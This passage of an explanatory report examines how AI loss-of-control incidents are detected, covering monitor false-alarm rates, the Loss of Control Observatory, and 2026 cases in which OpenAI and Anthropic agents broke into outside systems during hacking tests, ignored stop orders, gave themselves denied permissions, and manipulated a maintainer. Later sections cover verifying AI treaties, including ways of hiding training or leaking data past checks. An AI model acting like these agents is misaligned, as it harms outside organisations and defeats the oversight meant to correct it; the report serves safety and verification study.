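| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two independent monitors like the first, which must agree | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes nearly half of the alarms real, whereas catching the one dangerous event that the first monitor missed barely changes how much staff can trust an alarm. Requiring two monitors to agree makes an even larger share of alarms real, but misses two dangerous events instead of one. This calculation assumes that the monitors' mistakes are unrelated, and two copies of the same AI model reading the same logs would tend to make the same mistakes.

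How many false alarms people can tolerate depends on what they have to do in response to each one. A hundred a month is a nuisance if each takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time, but if each one halts a training run, the company will soon want to raise the alarm threshold. A higher threshold gives people less time to act, because the earliest signs are usually the most ambiguous.

### False alarms of nuclear war

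Nuclear early warning allows only a few minutes to judge an alarm, and a mistake could kill millions. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American and Canadian air-defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and decided within minutes that the attack was not real. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

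On 3 June 1980, American displays again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The displays at different command posts did not match, and the sensors had detected nothing. Engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

In the third case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and did not trust the new system. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only later in their flight, then found none. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

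In 1979 and 1980, a second source that looked for missiles in a different way showed that the warnings were false. Petrov had to decide before he had a second source, so he relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. AI developers can fairly easily check an alarm against a second source. For example, if software that reads an agent's written reasoning raises an alarm, staff can compare it with network records of what the agent did. Judging an alarm as Petrov did would be harder for them, because nobody knows from experience how a catastrophic loss of control begins.

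The three cases are famous examples from decades of operation, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The hit rate is even less certain because no nuclear attack has ever tested these systems. Developers may face the same problem with the worst AI incidents.

### Which incidents deserve an alarm

Noticing an event achieves little if the rules then class it as unimportant. Gomez and colleagues built a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and ran ten incidents through it. Their assessor works through eight criteria:

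1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military systems, put it out of scope?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, even with no known harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
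5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means it needs international coordination, "alert" means sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" means it needs no international response.

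| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok mass-produce sexualised fake images | Escalate | Many smaller harms, judged together |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Many smaller harms, judged together |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, lasting damage |
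| A network of websites seeds AI training data with Russian propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders, lasting damage |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Sign of wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military's AI targeting | Discard | Military exclusion |
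| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |

The allegation in the last case is that OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations and the company did not tell the authorities. A framework that covers only harm caused by AI will exclude such a case, even though it is a clear example of a warning that was not passed on.

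In the exercise, Gomez and colleagues found four faults in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The first is that the rules are triggered only by confirmed harm, which a developer may never learn about if it happens outside the company's systems. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Existing rules also treat each incident separately. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions together might rate 4 or 5.

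The third fault is that companies cannot test some thresholds in practice. An engineer has no tool to detect an "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights. California's figures for catastrophic harm are easy to check, but they are so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them. The EU's rules for banks and insurers use figures that a company already has, with thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

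Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, and some harms have neither. According to OpenAI's figures, about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm based on that number would sound either constantly or never, depending on where the threshold was set.

Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do with losses from fraud. Companies would first agree on categories so that their figures were comparable. They would then collect data continuously and decide how large a change should trigger an alarm.

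Suppose a company normally receives 100 reports of a certain harm each week, and the reports arrive independently. An alarm set to sound at more than 130 reports in a week would go off by chance about once in 11 years. If the true rate jumped to 150, the alarm would very probably sound in the first week. But if the rate crept up to 110, the alarm would have only about a 3% chance of sounding in any one week. To catch the slow change, the company would need a second rule based on smaller increases that last several weeks. Both rules depend on a reliable estimate of the normal level, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there are still too few recorded AI incidents to provide one for many kinds of harm.

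The four faults are convincing because anyone can check them against the laws. The results for the framework itself are weaker evidence because Gomez and colleagues designed it, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. Neither the fake images nor the psychological harm reached Level 4, the framework's threshold for severe harm, in any single category, so both escalations rested partly on judgement. The test also started from known incidents and included no large set of harmless events, so it could not measure how often the framework would miss an unreported danger or raise a false alarm.

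### Counting incidents from posts on X

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for incidents that might otherwise go unrecorded. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, set out the method, which relies on people posting screenshots of their AI systems misbehaving:

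1. Software searches X for posts that mention AI together with deception, disobedience or an expression of shock, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 it collected 3.39 million posts.
2. A cheap language model removes posts that are clearly about something else, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each post and its screenshots and scores the evidence out of 9. Its instructions tell it to pick the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
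4. The researchers merge posts about the same incident and exclude experiments. This left 698 incidents.

Most of the 698 cases are less dramatic than the observatory's name suggests. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count behaviour that is only covert or only unintended, as well as scheming in the strict sense. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports a later case in which a personal agent removed a stranger from a gym class waiting list so that its user could have the place.

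To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77, so it applied the scale about as consistently as a person. But the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the check does not show how many incidents the system misses across X, or how many of the 698 are mistakes. Claude and the experts could also agree about a screenshot that is fake. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which means the evidence is clear but is incomplete, concerns something minor or raises doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9.

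The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last. This may be because more people were posting, so the researchers compared two other counts.

| Count | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts that mention AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

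If incidents had only kept pace with posts about scheming, there would have been about 111 in the last month. More discussion therefore explains a modest part of the increase, but a nearly threefold rise remains. Greater use of AI agents could explain the rest. An agent that can delete files can misbehave in ways that a chatbot cannot, and the number of people using agents may have grown much faster than the number complaining about AI. If agents did three times as much work in March as in October, the rate of misbehaviour per task could have stayed the same. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data can't distinguish them from a real change in how models behave.

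Later counts do not show a steady climb either. The observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, treats July as a record. But the 319 incidents in February and March came to 10 a day, about the same rate as in July. The rate must have fallen in between and then recovered, unless the observatory changed its method.

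The observatory finds incidents that other collections miss. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents of every kind from May to July 2026. The observatory counted 464 in June and July alone. It probably still undercounts, as Eastern Eye notes, because someone has to notice the behaviour, recognise that it matters and post about it on X. Most of the people who do this are software developers.

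Intelligence agencies distinguish strategic warning, that a kind of danger is growing, from tactical warning, that a particular attack is coming. The observatory arguably gave strategic warning. By March 2026 it had recorded agents that ignored orders to stop, gave themselves permissions they had been denied and found ways around blocks. In its highest-scoring incident, a coding agent publicly attacked a maintainer for rejecting its work. Similar behaviour, on a larger scale, caused the incidents of that summer. But nobody could have learned from X which company would have the next incident or when, because the agents involved ran inside developers' and testers' own systems.

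### Who noticed the incidents of July and August 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
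| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and blocks the routes it has found |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent it cannot identify |
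| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The first sign came about 46 days before the break-in, the June alert 14 days before and the July security incident six days before. These lead times were much longer than the minutes available in 1983, but the people who had the signs did not recognise what they meant. In early July, OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had seen such messages in May.

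The June alert was hard to interpret because agents in a test of hacking ability are supposed to do things that look like hacking, so a tool that detects suspicious network activity will keep finding it. The innocent explanation was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Petrov faced a similar choice in 1983 and was right to prefer the innocent explanation. A better alarm for such tests would ignore hacking inside the permitted area and respond only when an agent leaves it.

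Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which dates the agents' activity from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days. This period starts earlier than OpenAI's dates for the break-in because it includes what the agents did first on other companies' systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) reports that the activity ended after the security team cut the agents' network access.

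Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts security signals flagged the intrusion. Much of the activity took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. Commercial AI models then refused to help analyse the logs because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run itself and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It also reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible.

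The incident was linked to OpenAI partly by chance. The alert of 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI's network, and nobody at first linked it to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. But Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have made the link anyway. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement a day after telling Hugging Face, which is quick, but ten days had passed since the first break-in.

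Anthropic's case took longer to come to light. After the news about OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past evaluation runs, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The review found three incidents (Infosecurity Magazine later counted four) in which Anthropic's model Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, included the three incidents in a public bulletin.

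The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would have mixed those six with some 1,400 false alarms. The base-rate problem is therefore much worse than in the example of 10 dangers among 10,000 events. But one of the runs contained a very strong sign. Claude wrote in its reasoning that its planned action would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and then concluded that the internet was staged. A monitor looking for that kind of statement might have raised far fewer false alarms than one looking for unusual network activity.

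The third disclosure came from AISI on 4 August. During its own hacking tests, in which it had allowed internet access, it recorded 17 actions that it had not authorised. An agent running Claude took 15 of them and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, a volunteer outside the test, recognised the attempt and refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, so this was a near miss, perhaps because the maintainer was alert.

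| Incident | Who first recognised something wrong | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face recognised the intrusion; OpenAI recognised its own role | Days for Hugging Face; about nine days after the first break-in for OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in a review of old records | About three months for the earliest case |
| AISI | The maintainer of the software project | Before the code went in |

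In two of the three disclosures, then, an outsider recognised the trouble before it was publicly linked to an AI test. But all three concern tests that somebody eventually examined. The number of similar incidents in records that no company has reviewed is unknown, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents are recognised.

### A Level 2 warning

On 6 August, IST placed the incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale of 0 to 5. Its reasons were that the behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems and that the separate cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

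The rating is defensible, but the scale allows others, as it did in the Replit case. IST found three indicators in the AISI case alone: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. That points towards Level 4, but the case involved no known harm and people could still stop the agents, which both support a lower rating. Someone who gave more weight to the number of indicators could reasonably choose Level 3.

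The rating also came after the break-ins, when the danger had already caused harm. IST's list of what the incidents had in common is more useful for prevention. In every case, some safeguards were off, nobody was watching the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. A tester can check all three before a test begins. Many tests that meet these conditions will end without trouble, so the conditions predict incidents poorly. But the sensible response, turning on monitoring or closing the route, is easy enough to do every time.

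### Signs that are easier to see afterwards

OpenAI later found more signs in its records. Hacking tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to join in. During one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, the model increasingly probed computer systems outside its task. Gomez and colleagues want companies to watch for rising rates of this kind, and this one appeared before the incident.

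It is harder to know whether the rise could have been recognised as a warning at the time, because OpenAI was looking for the origins of an incident it already knew about. To show that increased probing is a precursor, OpenAI would have to compare this training run with others and find out how often the same increase occurred without an incident following.

The same doubt applies to the company's claim about its new monitors. Before the incident, OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the current version would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to stop the tests. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make the monitor better at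 finding this behaviour, so the incident is no longer a fair test of it. The company has also not given a false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that raised alarms constantly would also have paged the team before the break-in.

Tests before release may also be getting less informative. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Claude did when it took the real internet for a staged one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several models making this mistake in ordinary use.

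Outside reviewers have similar doubts about their own tools. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that companies had moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up with what the models can do.

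### What would settle the question

In the incidents of 2026, warning signs existed, in one case for weeks, and people or software recorded them. But nobody yet knows whether a monitor can reliably detect such signs without producing so many false alarms that staff stop looking. Companies could find out by publishing, for each monitor, how many runs it covered, how many alarms it raised, how many of those were real, and how long each took. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Each of these alerts should therefore end with a verdict that can be counted.

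The hit rate is harder to measure, because a company does not know about the dangers it missed. To estimate it, the company could have an outside team insert simulated escapes into its logs at random times, without telling the staff on duty, and count how many the staff catch. If they caught 20 out of 20, the true hit rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. To be similarly confident that the rate is at least 99%, the company would need them to catch about 300 out of 300.

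Planted cases are limited to what the testers can imagine, so real incidents that the monitor's designers have never seen would be a better test. OpenAI could run its monitor on the records of Anthropic's six runs, mixed with thousands of harmless ones, and Anthropic could do the same with OpenAI's records.

The Loss of Control Observatory lacks data on how much work AI agents do. If developers published the number of agent tasks each month, researchers could calculate incidents per million tasks and see whether the 4.9-fold rise reflected worse behaviour or wider use. Even then, a count of minor incidents could not give the hit rate for a catastrophe that has never occurred. It could at most show whether the systems with the most minor incidents are also the ones that later have serious incidents.

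## Can AI development be checked without exposing secrets?

Most of the warning signs of 2026 were in developers' own records. A rival government that wanted to check a promise about AI would ask for similar records, which companies and states guard closely.

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will start a training run above a certain size without telling the other. An American inspector visits a Chinese data centre to check that a declared run stayed within the limit. The inspector would want to know how many chips are there, how they are connected, how busy they have been and what they were running. Daley points out that this information would also reveal how quickly China can bring computing power together, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. An inspector who sees less learns fewer secrets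 but is less likely to notice cheating.

### Why states refuse inspections

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control of any kind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Arming is expensive, so two rivals would both gain if they could settle their dispute on the same terms without it.
2. A state will keep such a deal only if the other side would probably catch it cheating. The other side therefore has to see enough.
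3. Whatever lets the other side see enough may also show it things it could use in a war. To prove that none of its bases holds a banned weapon, for example, a state has to reveal where its bases are, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes.
4. A deal is possible only if some level of openness exposes cheating without giving away too much. If there is no such level, both states keep arming.

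In their model, a state that arms in secret is exposed if it succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons, or if the other side detects the attempt earlier. If λ is the chance of success in a given period and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). If λ is 10% and spies and satellites detect 20% of unfinished attempts, the chance of exposure is 28%. If inspectors raise detection to 80%, it is 82%. The model is probably too optimistic for AI. A state that secretly trains a powerful AI system doesn't have to show it to anyone, so exposure would depend almost entirely on detection.

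Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They find that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. They rarely accepted inspectors, and only when they thought the risk was mild.

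Those rare cases matter here because engineers may be able to reduce the risk. They would need what Daley calls "filterability", which means that a check reveals only whether the inspected side is complying, and that side can confirm what information left the building. He considers it unproven against a hostile state. Even a series of simple confirmations of compliance could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems may extract more from stored data than today's can.

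### What outsiders can learn unaided

Governments would not need inspectors if they could learn enough from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used public sources to catalogue large AI data centres. Epoch AI listed candidates, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images.

Epoch AI located sites that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

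Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency that searched thoroughly would find more. But the agency could still miss small ones, because analysts recognise data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. This method works reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may fail below that.

### Four claims and six layers

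Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a checker would have to confirm:

- The declared models really came from the declared training.
- Those models meet the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Someone trying to cheat would target whichever of the four claims has the weakest checks, so strong checks on the other three can't make up for that weakness.

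Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, but they expect a determined state could currently get round the three technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

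Each layer is meant to catch violations that the others miss. Three independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together catch seven out of eight. But network taps and power sensors are not fully independent, because both sit in declared buildings and would miss a hidden site.

The newest work on the subject is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Roughly, a negotiator can have people inspect, ask an operator for evidence that is hard to fake, or have equipment in the data centre keep a record. Shih and colleagues want governments to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with public authorities and industry.

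After a workshop of about 40 specialists in Berkeley, the engineer Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. It will be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept a method that only Americans have examined.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. These inspections would reveal the size and layout of the site but not the work done there.

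Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance of finding at least one gap in n checks is:

1 − 0.99^n

With 300 checks, the chance is about 95%. If only 0.1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks to have the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 300 checks would do almost as well at a site with a million chips.

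Small thefts are much harder to find. If 17 of the 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors would have to check about 16,000. The inspectors also have to choose which chips to check, and do so at short notice, or the operator could replace the missing ones before they arrive.

Sampling from the operator's list can't detect chips that were left off it, however many checks the inspectors make. A state could therefore pass every inspection at its declared sites while training a forbidden model elsewhere. Counting chips also doesn't show what they were used for before the inspection.

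Chips could instead report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the chip's maximum distance from each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore makes the round trip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 km away. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster. The method would reveal only a rough location. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think that chips would need better protection against tampering.

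American lawmakers have taken up this idea to stop chip smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a provision in the proposed Chip Security Act that would require location checks on advanced American AI chips. It also describes two ideas from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation: chips that work only with a valid licence, and networking restrictions that stop buyers from combining chips into large clusters. Location checks could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was now in China, but they would not cover chips that China makes itself.

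Governments could also track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Monitors at a few factories could therefore count most new chips, even those bound for small sites, but not the millions already sold.

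### What the chips are doing

A chip uses power differently when it trains a model than when it answers users' questions, mainly because training regularly stops to update the model. Several teams have tested whether a checker could recognise training from a chip's power use without seeing any code or data.

The easiest readings to obtain come from the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report that an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to detect disguised training with 98.2% accuracy on average, but only 42.6% for the hardest disguise. But the operator's own software supplies these readings, so a cheating operator could fake them.

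Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. They then disguised training in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% after they added a rule for it. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

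In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports a November test of a different method. The software was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically three seconds after the training began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

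These are good results for a single chip, but they would not transfer easily to a large site. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A checker could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raise them together, as they should during a large training run, but this approach would need its own test. Kimpson's AI model was tiny by commercial standards, with 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. Both teams used an H200 hosted by the same engineering firm, so these results come from very little hardware.

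Kimpson also found a weakness that matters for treaties. A checker has to record examples of permitted work before monitoring starts, and if an operator corrupts that recording, the system can miss hidden training and raise no alarm. If the recording only leaves out a kind of permitted work, the system usually gives constant false alarms, so the checker knows that something is wrong.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much work a chip has done. The energy needed for one calculation varies, and the operator controls many of the factors that affect it. The same total energy use could therefore come from a few calculations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that could go undetected if inspectors knew only total power use,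 as a fraction of what the machine can do. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they got 1.16 in the worst case, so the power readings ruled out almost nothing. The figure is above 1 because hidden calculations can be of a faster type than the declared ones. With the fullest set of extra checks they considered, it fell to 0.059.

Whether 0.059 is good enough depends on the limit. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would leave room for as much hidden work as 5,900 chips can do. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, 5,900 chips would need 13 years to train a model with 10^27 operations, roughly the scale of today's leading models, but only five days to train one with 10^24.

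The probes could themselves expose secrets, which they are meant to avoid. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other studies in which researchers used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. A checker could agree to record only this coarser signal, which should leak less. Someone would still have to measure how much less, because their study tested detection, not leakage.

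Another way to protect secrets is to make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything outside. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the huge flow of data that a large training run needs. Inspectors would examine cables and switches and would not need to see code.

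### Whether a training run matches its declaration

Some rules cover how a company trains a model as well as how much computing power it uses. A checker then has to know whether the company's account of the training is true. One option is to repeat small parts of it:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and gives the checker a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
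2. After the run, the checker picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
3. The operator loads the snapshots, data and code for those intervals into a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak them.
4. Computers there repeat the training for each interval and compare the result with the next snapshot. The checker learns only whether they match.

If 5% of the intervals are false, repeating 60 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. The amount of computation this takes depends on the length of the intervals. If the training run is divided into 1,000 intervals, 60 of them make up 6% of the run. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a trusted centre with 1,000 H100s would need almost five years to repeat them. With 100,000 intervals, the centre would need about 17 days, but the operator would have to store 100 times as many snapshots.

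Scher and Thiergart call the trusted data centre "a tall order". Neither China nor the United States would want the other's government to control the building that holds its best laboratory's code. The repeated calculations also have to match closely, but computers doing the same work can round slightly differently.

Network taps could supply the evidence for such checks. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash everything that passed through and send the checker only the hashes, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the checker could pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. If 0.1% of the records were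 false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The device splits the light in optical cables so that each side can see what the other receives. Neither has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts.

The taps would catch the results of undeclared work as they left the building, but not the work itself. An operator could also hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, or piece of text, that a model produces, because repeated calculations don't match perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used site with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would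 reduce this leakage, and some developers have already done so for their own models.

Cryptography may remove the need to show anyone the data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that modern methods can already prove that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. That is encouraging, especially from a Chinese university, but each proof covers only a particular claim. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model, using little computation, passed a proof meant to show that a real model was running. Proving that one calculation took place also doesn't rule out others.

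Chips with built-in protection are closer to everyday use. Confidential computing keeps data and code in a protected part of the chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft already offers it for AI and that OpenAI and Anthropic have similar efforts. These services protect customers from a company that has a commercial reason to keep their trust. A treaty would need chips that can resist a government that physically holds them and has years to break in, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough. China would also have to trust reports from chips that an American company designed.

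The same protected hardware could run safety tests on a secret model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of Scher and Thiergart's work, raises the possibility of having an AI system examine the secrets and report only its conclusion. Both governments would have to trust that system. They would also learn only what the test could measure, and MIRI thinks it is still difficult to evaluate what the most advanced models can do.

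### Asking people

Employees can reveal things that no device in a declared building can, including a hidden site. This check is stronger when more people know about a project. Suppose each person involved in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. As AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, secret projects will need fewer people, and this check will get weaker.

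Staff may also reveal more than the rules require. Baker and colleagues therefore want whistleblower programmes to be confidential and limited to specific violations. An employee would report an undeclared training run, for example, but not how the company trains its models.

| Method | What it could catch | What it reveals | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Size and layout of the site | Ready to use |
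| Chips report their location | Smuggled or moved chips | Rough location | Proposed; needs more secure chips |
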